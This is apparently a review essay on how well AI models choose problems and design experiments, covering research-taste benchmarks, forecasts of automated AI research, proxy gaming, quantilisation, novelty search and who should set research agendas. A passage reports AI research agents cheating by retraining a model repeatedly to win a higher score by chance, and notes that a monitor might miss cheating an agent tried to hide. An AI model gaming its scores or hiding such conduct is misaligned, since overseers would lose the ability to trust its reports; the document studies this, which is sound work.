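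The comparison was also uneven because the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals with a colleague. More reasoning might partly make up for the lack of discussion, since Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap. In another study, GPT-6 Astra, released after the benchmark, agreed with three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

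### Choosing the question

In November 2026, Hall and Myers published SnyderBench, a test of problem choice and study design in political science. They named it after the political economist Jim Snyder, one of Hall's former advisers. Nineteen models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, each read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics.

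Doctoral students and AI models compared these proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Snyder, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which proposal would teach them more about something important in American politics.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often suggested comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, even though the two groups usually differ in many other ways. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder more often than not. They had learned to look for natural experiments, where something close to chance determines who a policy or event affects. Very close elections are a common example, because districts a party narrowly wins tend to resemble those it narrowly loses.

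The newest models still mostly lost on the importance of their questions, partly because of how the comparison was designed. Hall and Myers chose highly cited papers from Snyder's long career, so other political scientists had already found his questions important, while the models' proposals had not been filtered in this way. A fairer test of choosing questions would include proposals that Snyder or his colleagues had not yet published, which Hall and Myers say they would like to try.

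The results on design may overstate the models' ability. Snyder's designs had to work with real data, whereas a proposal can rely on records that turn out to be missing or on a natural experiment that was not really random. Zhong and colleagues note that in earlier studies, experts initially preferred machine-written ideas, but less strongly once people had carried the ideas out.

Hall and Myers found that the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. The models could still lose to Snyder despite this disagreement. If each grader preferred Snyder's question 65% of the time, whichever two proposals she was reading, two graders would give the same answer in 0.65² + 0.35², or about 54%, of cases. That is barely more than chance, yet the models would lose clearly on average. The graders would then be responding to something Snyder's questions have in common,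 without sharing a view about which particular questions are best.

Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful target in political science. Or people may value a question partly because a person asked it, although this would not easily explain the choices of graders who did not know who wrote each question. It may also be that some questions really are better but doctoral students cannot yet recognise them. Including questions by less celebrated political scientists would show whether graders can tell Snyder's questions from those of his peers.

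### Is it fair to compare a model with what its field did next?

IdeaTaste uses a field's later papers, rather than graders, as the standard. Zhong and colleagues measured how often agents' proposals matched papers published in 2026, and used the rate at which those papers matched one another as the human level. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, the agents reached 26% of the human level for the earlier work they cited and 18% for their ideas.

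Matching is useful as a test because it records what researchers spent their time on and doesn't require anyone to predict which ideas will succeed. However, people who published in August 2026 could read papers and try models from earlier that year, while the agents' library stopped at the end of 2025. Researchers in a field also copy one another, so the human level partly reflects fashion. As with Jiang's measure, a model would get no credit for an important question that everyone had neglected.

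Models that match more human ideas do not always write better proposals. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which was which. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching ideas, yet the reviewers rated its proposals higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. Training models to match future papers could easily make their proposals worse.

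Zhong and colleagues used the same reviews to ask whether proposals that matched no paper were overlooked opportunities. They concluded that these proposals were weaker, because reviewers rated their chance of success 26 points below that of comparable papers on a 100-point scale, while proposals that did match a paper trailed by 15. But both kinds of proposal trailed by 11 points in overall rating. The papers also described completed work, which probably made success look more likely. The reviews were not completely blind in practice either, since reviewers guessed that 86% of the agents' proposals came from AI.

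The agents' apparent weakness at concrete approaches is nearly the reverse of what Hall and Myers found in political science, where the models' designs were better than their questions. The figures for machine learning systems, when agents chose their own topics, suggest a reason to doubt that the conflict is as sharp as it seems:

| Source of the match | Share of 2026 papers matched on problem | Share matched on approach |
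|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Both the models and other researchers rarely matched a paper's approach. Llama reached about 25% of the human level on problems and 20% on approaches, while DeepSeek reached about 4% and 6%. In the other three areas, DeepSeek fell further behind the human level on approaches than on problems, but Llama did not. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether models have particular trouble with approaches.

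Zhong and colleagues also helped the agents find directions by assigning them topics and letting them read one another's proposals. In one comparison on research automation, DeepSeek's agents covered 192 different tasks with this help, while people covered 200 in the 2026 papers. When the agents chose freely, they wrote the same number of proposals but covered only 36 tasks.

Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals up to 17-fold, until the agents had written as many proposals as the field had published papers. The match with human ideas improved a little, then levelled off well below the human level. This supports the earlier point that a search cannot find ideas its proposer does not produce, however long it runs. But the six models tested were mostly small or inexpensive, and did not include the leading models that did well on TasteVal and SnyderBench.

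### Why might experiments and problems give different results?

Together, these tests are fairly strong evidence that the best models have at least matched experts at improving a measurable result on a fixed problem. The evidence that models choose worse problems than experts do is weaker, because it comes mostly from SnyderBench, whose graders disagreed, and IdeaTaste, which measures resemblance to a field.

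Some of the contrast may come from how researchers score each task. TasteVal compares measured results, so a model can beat every expert. A benchmark made of experts' preferences, such as TASTE, gives a model no credit for seeing something the experts missed. If models became better than people at choosing problems, this kind of benchmark would record many of their best choices as mistakes.

Feedback may matter as well. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt and could learn from each result, whereas in TASTE a model has to choose between two proposals after only reading them. That could explain why Opus 5 beat the experts on TasteVal but performed close to chance on TASTE. TasteVal would then partly measure skill at automated search, as well as the judgement needed to choose well before seeing any results. But feedback cannot explain why the models' designs were better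 than their questions on SnyderBench, since they tested neither.

A more direct test would be to give experts and models the same broad field, let each choose a problem, and fund the projects long enough to see their results. Several people would have to judge the results without knowing who chose each problem. This would be slow and expensive, and the judges might still disagree about which discoveries mattered.

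### What would this mean for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters want to know how good AI research taste is because better taste lets a laboratory make more progress with the same computers. Until TasteVal, they had to rely on expert opinion about how fast AI research taste was improving. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements into two existing models and describe the results as naive extrapolations.

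Both forecasting models relate taste to general capability, which Jaffe and Sherburn measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in this index. With the settings the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used in August 2026, the AI Futures Model assumed about 8 points per doubling.

Using the faster rate raised the probability of a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In this scenario, improvements in taste alone make AI research accelerate ever faster. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

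In the other model, Cunningham and colleagues examine when AI could keep improving its own algorithms without further help. In their model, the TasteVal trend is enough for self-sustaining progress across most of the range they consider plausible, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also took more than about 30% of the budget, it would not be self-sustaining at all.

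These results depend on the trend continuing and also holding in the largest laboratories, which run many experiments at once. TasteVal used one processor and ran experiments one at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn think taste is probably improving even faster for experiments run in parallel, which would make their estimate too cautious.

The AI Futures Model also assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste, including problem choice, improve as fast as the measured part. SnyderBench gives some reason to doubt this, because in 2026 the models overtook Snyder on design but mostly not on the importance of their questions. Jaffe and Sherburn say their forecasting results are upper bounds if problem choice is improving more slowly.

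## What can keep a search pointed at what researchers care about?

A model that beats experts at raising a score will probably also be good at finding that score's flaws. As remedies, researchers have proposed improving the score, checking it against something else, or limiting how hard the search optimizes it.

### Testing on data the search has not seen

The most common remedy is to keep some data out of the search. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelled data for each machine learning competition into three parts. The agent trains its models on 80% of the data. A separate program scores them on another 10%, and the search uses these scores to decide what to build on. The last 10% is used only after the search ends, to choose which model to submit. The agent never sees the labels in the two smaller parts, so it cannot train on them or report a false score.

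This arrangement mainly protects against luck, because a model that happened to suit the examples used during the search has no special advantage on the fresh ones. In earlier work, agents had often got worse over long searches, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute to noisy evaluation and not to agents memorising the data. With the new arrangement, the agent's average position in the competitions rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72.

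But all three parts come from the same source, so they share its flaws. Bertran and colleagues also assume that training and validation data come from the same distribution. They found that agents rarely overfit to one sample, but that sample may still not represent what people want.

If published arithmetic problems nearly always contained the word "altogether" when the answer was a sum, a model could learn to add whenever that word appears. It would do equally well on held-out problems from the same collection and on problems from another publisher with the same habit. The trick would fail only on problems that don't follow this pattern, such as a prescription typed in by a pharmacist.

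Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, found that this happens in question answering, where a model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. They ranked models trained on the popular SQuAD dataset by accuracy on five other datasets, and again by how little the models depended on five known shortcuts, such as choosing words that appear close to the question's own words. They measured dependence on a shortcut by comparing each model's accuracy on questions that the shortcut solves with its accuracy on questions where the shortcut fails.

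If a new dataset is a good test, the two rankings should agree. A correlation of 1 means they match completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for TriviaQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. An ordinary test on held-out SQuAD questions had a correlation of 0.70, so two of the five new datasets were much worse tests than SQuAD itself.

Štefánik and colleagues then trained models on the other datasets and found that they learned the same kinds of shortcut. A model can therefore improve its score on a new dataset by relying more on a shortcut. They measured the shortcuts on SQuAD questions, which may have favoured the SQuAD test. They could also only check for shortcuts that somebody had already identified, a limit that applies to anyone who designs a test.

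*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sets conditions for a useful test of this kind. The new data must clearly differ from the training data, the problem must have a definite solution, and most current models should struggle with it. Even a carefully designed test can fail. After language models did suspiciously well on one benchmark of common-sense reasoning, researchers re-examined it and found more shortcuts than its designers had expected.

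Scoring a search on several benchmarks at once makes it less likely that one shortcut will work on all of them. Chen and colleagues had three teams of eight agents search for defences against jailbreaks, and scored each team on a different benchmark. In the three teams, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the team's own benchmark. On benchmarks a team had not seen, its winning method was on average no better than the untrained model. In the main study, where agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks together, the gains did carry over.

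A held-out test also loses some of its value each time someone uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used held-out scores to pick among their leading methods, so they treated the Petri audits, which had played no part in that choice, as the final test.

A small test can miss real damage to a model. All ten methods that Chen and colleagues reported made the small models worse at following instructions, five by 9.5 to 12 points. Every method still passed their test, because it had only 200 prompts and could rule out only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points.

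### Searching less hard

A proxy usually becomes less reliable as optimisation increases, so a researcher could optimise less, most easily by stopping the search early. In the earlier example of a test with rare, huge bugs, stopping after 100 to 200 ideas would have given a better result than any longer search. But the top score kept rising throughout, so the researcher couldn't have used it to decide when to stop. They would need to run a slower but better test on the leading ideas from time to time, and could stop when those results stopped improving.

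Stopping too early also has risks. In Chen and colleagues' audits, a method near the bottom of the deception leaderboard slightly improved the benchmark scores but left the model behaving worse than it had with no training.

When errors follow a bell curve, stopping a search early only loses value, because a larger search still finds a better idea on average. A laboratory that saw its agents getting worse over long searches, as in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' result, might have cut the searches short, when the better response was to fix the evaluation.

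Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed quantilisation, a more precise way to hold back a search, in a 2016 paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser starts from a distribution of options that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by its probability in the original distribution.

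No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If D(a) is the original probability of option a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of picking from the original distribution. The limit is a factor of ten for the top 10% and a factor of 100 for the top 1%.

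Suppose a machine has 1,000 ideas, all equally likely, with values that follow a standard bell curve. The test measures every idea's value exactly, except for one flawed idea that exploits a bug and gets the highest score. The flawed idea might be worthless or do serious harm, which we can represent with a value of −100.

| Choice | Chance of picking the flawed idea | Expected value if the flawed idea is worth 0 | Expected value if it is worth −100 |
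|---|---|---|---|
| Any idea at random | 0.1% | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Random from top 10% | 1% | 1.74 | 0.74 |
| Random from top 1% | 10% | 2.41 | −7.59 |
| Highest score | 100% | 0.00 | −100 |

The best fraction depends on how bad the flaw could be. If the worst outcome is a wasted project, picking from the top 1% is better, but if the flaw could do great harm, picking from the top 10% is much safer. Picking at random also gives up some value when no idea is flawed. In that case, the highest-scoring idea would have been worth 3.24 on average, compared with 2.65 for a random choice from the top 1% and 1.75 for one from the top 10%.

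A machine could get nearly the same protection by stopping early. If it tested 16 of the ideas at random and kept the best, it would have a 1.6% chance of picking the flawed idea. Otherwise, the expected value of its pick would be about 1.77. The risk is slightly higher than when choosing from the top 10%, but the machine needs only 16 tests instead of 1,000.

Both approaches assume that bad ideas are rare to begin with. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilisation to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. For research ideas, the heap would probably be an AI model's own proposals. If 100 of the 1,000 proposals exploited the bug and outscored the rest, every proposal in the top 10% would be an exploit. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic's agents found so many ways to cheat on some tasks.

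The risk also accumulates with each choice. A search that made 100 separate choices, each with a 1% chance of picking a flawed idea, would pick at least one 63% of the time. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, which is a problem for a method meant to guide a long series of experiments.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that quantilization's guarantee requires a limit on how much the score can underrate an option. That assumption is reasonable for a score that overlooks side effects, but research scores also overlook benefits. An idea that barely improves a benchmark may open up a new field. Carey shows that if the missing considerations can add unlimited value but subtract only a limited amount, either taking the highest score or imitating people gives a better guarantee than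 quantilization does.

Carey also tried quantilisation on three simulated tasks. He ranked recordings of people doing each task by a flawed score and trained a model to imitate the top fraction. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. An ordinary optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the optimiser on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

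*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects limits on the amount of optimisation because the benefit would not justify restricting good plans along with bad ones. It treats limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to plan as more promising. If an agent's reward for each step depends on an overseer's approval and not on the step's later consequences, training gives it no reason to learn a trick that takes several steps to work. Such an agent would propose experiments that its overseer considers promising, so the search would be about as good as the overseer's taste.

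### Rewarding what is new

Restraining a search does not help if its score is misleading from the start. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested the more radical idea of ignoring the score and rewarding novelty. They evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. One version of the program favoured robots that finished close to the goal, while the other, called novelty search, favoured robots that finished somewhere new.

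Novelty search measures how far a robot's finishing point x is from the k nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest of those points. The distance to the goal does not appear anywhere in the formula.

The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the true route began by leading away from it. Rewarding robots for closeness to the goal kept them in the dead ends, because any robot that set off along the true route got a worse score at first. This method produced a successful robot in only three of 40 runs, while novelty search did so in 39. Once some robots had filled a dead end, others gained nothing by finishing there, so novelty search favoured those that got past the next wall.

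Research can be deceptive in the same way. Teaching a model to write out its intermediate steps might at first make it less accurate at arithmetic, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A search that kept only immediate improvements would drop the idea, but novelty search might keep developing it long enough to show whether it works.

However, novelty is also a proxy. Lehman and Stanley had to decide which differences counted, and they chose where the robot finished, which is closely related to solving a maze. If they had counted every new pattern of wheel movements, the robots could have kept producing new ones without getting anywhere. The walls helped too. When they opened the maze to the outside, novelty search failed in nearly every run, because a robot could always find somewhere new by wandering off.

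Research has few constraints of this kind. A machine could train a model only on problems containing the number seven, then only on those containing eight, and each experiment would be new. Someone has to decide which differences are interesting, and that judgement is a large part of research taste.

Chen and colleagues used an AI judge to rate each method's novelty by searching the literature and estimating how likely a researcher would be to think of it. When the judge accepted only surprising methods, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human researchers' ideas averaged only 36 and 41, so asking people for ideas would not have made the search more novel by this measure. However, the audits showed that more surprising methods were not always better.

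Novelty may be most useful when a search has run out of easy improvements. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six AI research agents and found that the variety of their solutions had no significant association with final performance. A simple agent that always built on its best result nearly matched the best of the more elaborate ones. Simple agents of this kind tended to do well where improvements were plentiful, while broader searches did better where improvements were scarce. A seventh agent, which explored more widely only when its progress stalled, outperformed the other six. With this approach, the score still guides the search, so exploring more widely helps when progress stalls but doesn't correct a badly chosen goal.

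### Judging the result or the process behind it

If no score or measure of novelty is reliable enough, someone has to examine the research itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes two ways to do this. Suppose some professors write a textbook on string theory. A reader can judge the output by checking the book's claims, or judge the process by asking who the professors are, how they worked, and whether people like them usually get such things right.

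Most real evaluation combines the two. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper does not rerun every experiment, partly because she has good reason to think her colleague was trying to find the truth. She has less reason to assume this of an AI agent, so she must check its output more thoroughly.

Some problems can be found only by examining how the work was done. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the full record of each agent's work, including its reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had retrained the same model repeatedly to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Inspecting the final model would not have revealed the retraining, because the model was exactly what the agent's paper described. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard. A monitor like this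 might miss an agent that tried hard to hide its cheating, which these agents did not.

Carlsmith uses the distinction to explain why alignment research may be especially hard to automate. He contrasts three kinds of work. When a task has a clear number to improve, the output is easy to judge. Ordinary empirical science is harder to judge because someone has to interpret the experiments, but he thinks people have a good record of judging it. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle most disputes, so people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

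Alignment research includes all three. Measuring how often a model gives in to a user's false belief is close to the first. Deciding whether a whole strategy would keep a superintelligent system safe is largely conceptual, and experts disagree about which work of this kind is good. Carlsmith suggests automating the empirical part first. Thousands of automated experiments could then improve the methods for judging the conceptual part, for instance by testing whether debates between AI models help people spot errors.

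Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the empirical part is as easy to judge as it looks. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous system by giving it the chance to do great harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models. They then have to decide how far the results apply to the system they are worried about, and they can misjudge this even when the experiment is flawless.

The decision becomes harder when there are many results to combine. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and ten studies all find it safe. Each study would always find a safe system safe, but would also find a dangerous one safe half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the chance is still 33%. Bowkis and colleagues expect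 AI agents to make this problem worse, because copies of one model share training data and ways of reasoning. An automated search could produce 1,000 studies that depend on the same assumption without adding much evidence.

Judging the process is difficult for a related reason. Developers can train an agent on research tasks that people know how to mark and hope that it will be equally reliable on tasks they can't mark, but they can't measure whether it is without marking those tasks. Bowkis and colleagues include the choice of which research directions deserve resources among the tasks people can't mark. Training on people's approval doesn't solve the problem, since it also teaches an agent to make the mistakes that people fail to notice.

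The disagreement is partly about what made science successful. Carlsmith points to broad agreement among experts and steady progress. Bowkis and colleagues reply that individual scientists have often judged badly, as when most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. They argue that science progressed because later experiments exposed such errors, and that alignment cannot rely on this because the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a dangerous system.

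Their argument is strongest for systems much more capable than people. For today's models, many failures show up in tests before they do serious harm, and Chen and colleagues' agents corrected several of them. To learn more, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people have solved since the agents were trained. Researchers would know the answers, so they could check an agent's judgement on questions that are normally hard to mark.

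### Does the signal have to come from the world?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that no arrangement of tests inside a laboratory will be enough to keep a search pointed at what researchers care about. Reed thinks that AI systems in a data centre cut off from the world would mostly learn to do well on benchmarks, while their real abilities outside AI research lagged far behind. Many people instead expect that once AI systems can do AI research, they will improve one another until they surpass people at almost everything.

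Reed argues that AI models get good at what they practise, but for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice rather than a record of the work itself. Learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Isolated researchers couldn't make up for the missing practice, because they couldn't tell whether a new model was better at, say, running a restaurant or only better at a restaurant benchmark. Even on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept. He concludes that AI will become generally capable only through slow and expensive use in the world.

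One reply is that a laboratory could simulate the practice. Simulation has worked best where people know all the rules. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI systems have surpassed people by the widest margin in domains that were the system's entire world, such as Go. A program could play millions of games against itself, each with an indisputable result.

Reed objects that a simulation of the economy would need facts that do not yet exist. Nobody knows how many people will want a new product until they can buy it. He compares this to playing a complex board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning, and the plan is useless within minutes because the other players do not behave as he imagined. This is a good reason to doubt simulations of customers or opponents, but a much weaker reason to doubt simulations in fields such as chemistry or engineering,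 where the facts do not depend on what anybody wants. In those fields, an imperfect simulation can still show which experiments are worth running.

Better sample efficiency, or learning more from less data, is a more serious challenge. Reed replies that it cannot help where there is no relevant data. This is true as long as the system stays in the data centre. But a system that learned a new job as quickly as a talented person would become good at it after a short period of use. The need for real experience might then delay general ability by months rather than decades.

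Reed anticipates this objection and doubts that isolated researchers could develop such a system, because they would need a wide range of real problems to compare learning methods on. But they would have some such problems, since mathematics, programming, games and experiments on small AI models all require a learner to cope with something new. It is unclear whether a method that learns quickly on these would also learn quickly in a hospital, and Reed largely assumes that it would not.

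Reed's argument does not apply in fields where a machine can check the answer exactly. He makes an exception for coding, because the text of a program is the work itself and not a description of it. The mathematical results of 2026, most of which came after his essay, show that the exception also covers mathematics. A proof checker supplies a reliable signal inside the data centre, and no customer has to approve the theorem. Much AI research can also be tested on computers, so isolated agents could become much better at it even if Reed is right about everything else.

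Chen and colleagues' experiments partly support both sides, since gains on several benchmarks at once carried over to unseen tests but gains on a single benchmark did not. The unseen tests were also made in a laboratory, so they don't show what would happen with real users. A better test of Reed's claim would be to have practitioners judge the work of successive models on a job for which the models' developers had collected no data.

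If he is right, real-world use is the best held-out test available for a system, because nobody designed it and the search cannot have fitted itself to it. A pharmacist who used the arithmetic model would soon discover that it accepts absurd prescriptions, which no benchmark had measured. But what people buy or use is also a proxy. Basic research may have no users for decades, and a sycophantic model may be popular. In alignment research, developers need to find the most important failures before anyone uses the system.

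## What is left for researchers' intentions and values?

Suppose the arithmetic researcher has money for one more project. Project A would make her model's sums more accurate, and it has an 80% chance of success. Project B would teach the model to flag prescriptions that make no sense, and it has a 20% chance. If B's success would be worth w times as much to her as A's, she should choose B when

0.2 × w > 0.8

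or in other words when w is more than 4. Someone who values B's success at three times A's should therefore choose A, and someone who values it at five times A's should choose B. They can agree on both probabilities and still make different choices.

If new evidence raised B's chance of success to 30%, the break-even weight would fall to about 2.7, and both people would choose B. But evidence about these chances can't show whether B's success is worth three times as much as A's or five times. A forecast of how many patients each project would protect would help, but someone would still have to compare, for example, many slightly wrong doses with a few fatal ones.

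### Worth pursuing, or likely to be true?

Philosophers of science use the term pursuit-worthiness for how far an idea deserves to be worked on, whether or not it is true. The concept owes much to Larry Laudan, who separated accepting a theory from pursuing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, explain that a scientist who accepts a theory treats it as true, while one who pursues it works out its consequences and applies it to new cases without having to believe it. Physicists know that the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, badly misrepresents real magnets, but they think it is worth studying. An analogy can be a good reason to work on a theory even if it is poor evidence for it, and a field can pursue two rival theories at once.

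The American philosopher Charles Peirce saw this choice as an economic one. Hypotheses arrive "in an overwhelming flood", he wrote, and testing each one takes time, energy and money. Duerr and Fischer follow him in comparing what researchers expect to learn from a project with what it costs. If A cost twice as much as B, and the researcher could spend the savings equally well, even the person who values B's success at only three times A's should choose B. She would get 0.6 units of expected value per unit of money from B and only 0.4 from A.

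A failed project can also be worth something. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not they found the particle. In the example, if a failed attempt at either project were worth more than a third as much as A's success, the person with a weight of three should again switch to B, because B is more likely to fail.

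Automated tests that need few resources make it less important to weigh small ideas against each other, but weighing still matters when large projects compete for the same processors or people.

Duerr and Fischer want competent scientists to weigh an idea's prospects of, for example, explaining more or fitting better with other theories. They don't expect anyone to reduce the choice to a formula, but they want scientists to check that the weights they use match their judgement of clear cases. A machine could help with that check by flagging when a researcher had weighted novelty heavily in one decision and ignored it in another.

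### Shared standards, different choices

Scientists can agree on what makes a theory good and still disagree about which theory is best. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Thomas Kuhn listed five standards that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning that a theory should lead to new findings. All five are imprecise, and they often conflict. Chemists once argued over whether burning involved oxygen or phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of materials before and after a reaction, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from. Chemists had to decide which mattered more, and Kuhn thought they could differ about that without violating any of the standards.

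His account of Copernicus illustrates the risk of searching by a single standard. The theory that the Earth moves round the Sun was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory until Kepler revised it, more than 60 years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall, and it didn't save astronomers any work in calculating planets' positions. But it explained the broad pattern of the planets' movements with one circle per planet instead of two, which mattered to Kepler. Scoring theories by accuracy alone would have given researchers no reason to keep working on it.

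It may be impossible to combine several standards into one ranking. Suppose three projects rank A, B, C by their chance of success, B, C, A by importance, and C, A, B by cheapness. Then A beats B on two standards out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so every project loses to another. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied a general result of this kind, Arrow's impossibility theorem, to scientific theories and concluded that under certain conditions no rule can turn such rankings into an overall one. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* responds by taking more seriously what Kuhn said about the subjective side of the choice. Another way out is to score how much better one project is than another on each standard, and add up the scores. But someone has to decide how much each score counts, which is the problem the researcher had with A and B.

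*The Material Theory of Induction* objects to calling such standards values, because people care about values for their own sake, whereas scientists use simplicity and the other standards to get closer to the truth. If that is right, how far to trust simplicity is a factual question, and a machine that had studied thousands of past theories might answer it better than Kepler could. The objection applies less to the choice between A and B, because whether absurd prescriptions matter more than wrong sums is not a question about how to find the truth.

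### Who should decide?

Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argued that scientists should choose their own problems by personal judgement. He thought such judgement relies on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. One of his examples is a set of simple experiments, published by Lord Rayleigh in 1947, that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. Polanyi thought this result, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought the work worth repeating, and they seem to have missed nothing by ignoring it. A search that scored results by how much physics they would overturn would have ranked this one near the top.

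Polanyi compared science to a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest when each can see what the others have done and looks for the next piece to add. If one person directed them all, the group would achieve no more than that person could alone. For the same reason, he thought that steering science towards public welfare was "impossible and indeed nonsensical". The argument counts against having a single AI model choose directions for thousands of laboratories, but less against using a team of agents that respond to one another's results, as Anthropic's agents did on their shared forum.

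Philip Kitcher disagreed with Polanyi about whose interests should count. As Khosrowi explains in the 2026 preprint *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Kitcher held that science should look for significant truths, ones that meet people's needs, rather than just any truth. On this view, pharmacists and patients have a claim to influence the choice between A and B, which Polanyi would have left to the researcher and her colleagues.

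### When a recommender changes its field

Khosrowi focuses on the difference between machines that carry out research and machines that help set its agenda. Biologists had already decided that protein structures were worth knowing when AlphaFold began to predict them. Newer systems forecast which topics will grow, or suggest questions to investigate. One of them, SciMuse, produced 4,400 research ideas for 110 research group leaders, mostly in the natural and social sciences. The leaders rated nearly a quarter of the ideas 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. SciMuse's developers then trained models to predict such ratings, and suggested that funding agencies might find these methods useful.

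A system like this may change the field it predicts. Scientists might take up a topic because the system recommended it, or avoid the topic because they expect too much competition. Khosrowi compares this to an economic model whose prediction of trouble at a bank causes the trouble by leading customers to withdraw their money. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a prediction of many infections persuades people to stay at home and fewer people are infected.

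A forecast can make itself true, as in the earlier example of a popular judge that favoured calculators, and this can greatly raise its measured accuracy. Suppose a system recommends ten topics, three of which scientists would have taken up anyway. If nobody sees the list, its accuracy is 30%. If scientists read it and take up eight, its accuracy is 80%, although the topics are no better. Good predictions of past research, which the system could not have influenced, are therefore a different kind of evidence from good predictions made once people are using it.

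Khosrowi lists five effects a recommender could have on scientists. It could speed up good work they would have done anyway, lead them to good ideas they would have missed, or save them from bad projects. It could also draw them into bad projects or away from good ones. To tell these effects apart, someone would need to know what the scientists would have done without the recommender and which projects were worth doing.

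Even a forecast that influenced nobody would leave that last question open. Scientists may be likely to combine two ideas because funders like both, or because the experts on each work at well-connected institutions. Khosrowi considers it a fallacy to conclude that they ought to combine them. An idea also isn't worth pursuing just because scientists are unlikely to think of it without help. Some systems look for such ideas, but an idea that nobody would otherwise pursue may just be a bad one.

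Khosrowi doubts that research can be neatly divided between people who choose the values and machines that find the best way of serving them, because people often find out what they value while the research is under way. Machine learning researchers, for example, took up algorithmic bias and began to compare definitions of fairness only as the field developed. A system's predictions may also reflect values that nobody chose. And researchers who compete for publications and funding have good reason to act on the system's recommendations without thinking about values for long.

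Khosrowi adds that existing systems, with the possible exception of Google's AI co-scientist, give people no way to state their values. This criticism already seems dated, because researchers can describe their aims to a language model in as much detail as they like, though the model may not weigh those aims as they would. The rest of his argument is mostly about what could happen. He acknowledges that it is still unclear how widely scientists will adopt these systems, and he recommends simulations and experiments to measure the systems' influence.

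### How much of the disagreement is about values?

Defenders of delegation can reply that people disagree about research mainly because they disagree about facts. In TASTE, different priorities explained only about a fifth of the disagreements among ten AI safety researchers, and about half came from questions that better information could often settle. Values would probably explain more of the disagreement among patients, pharmacists and funders, who have less in common than those researchers do.

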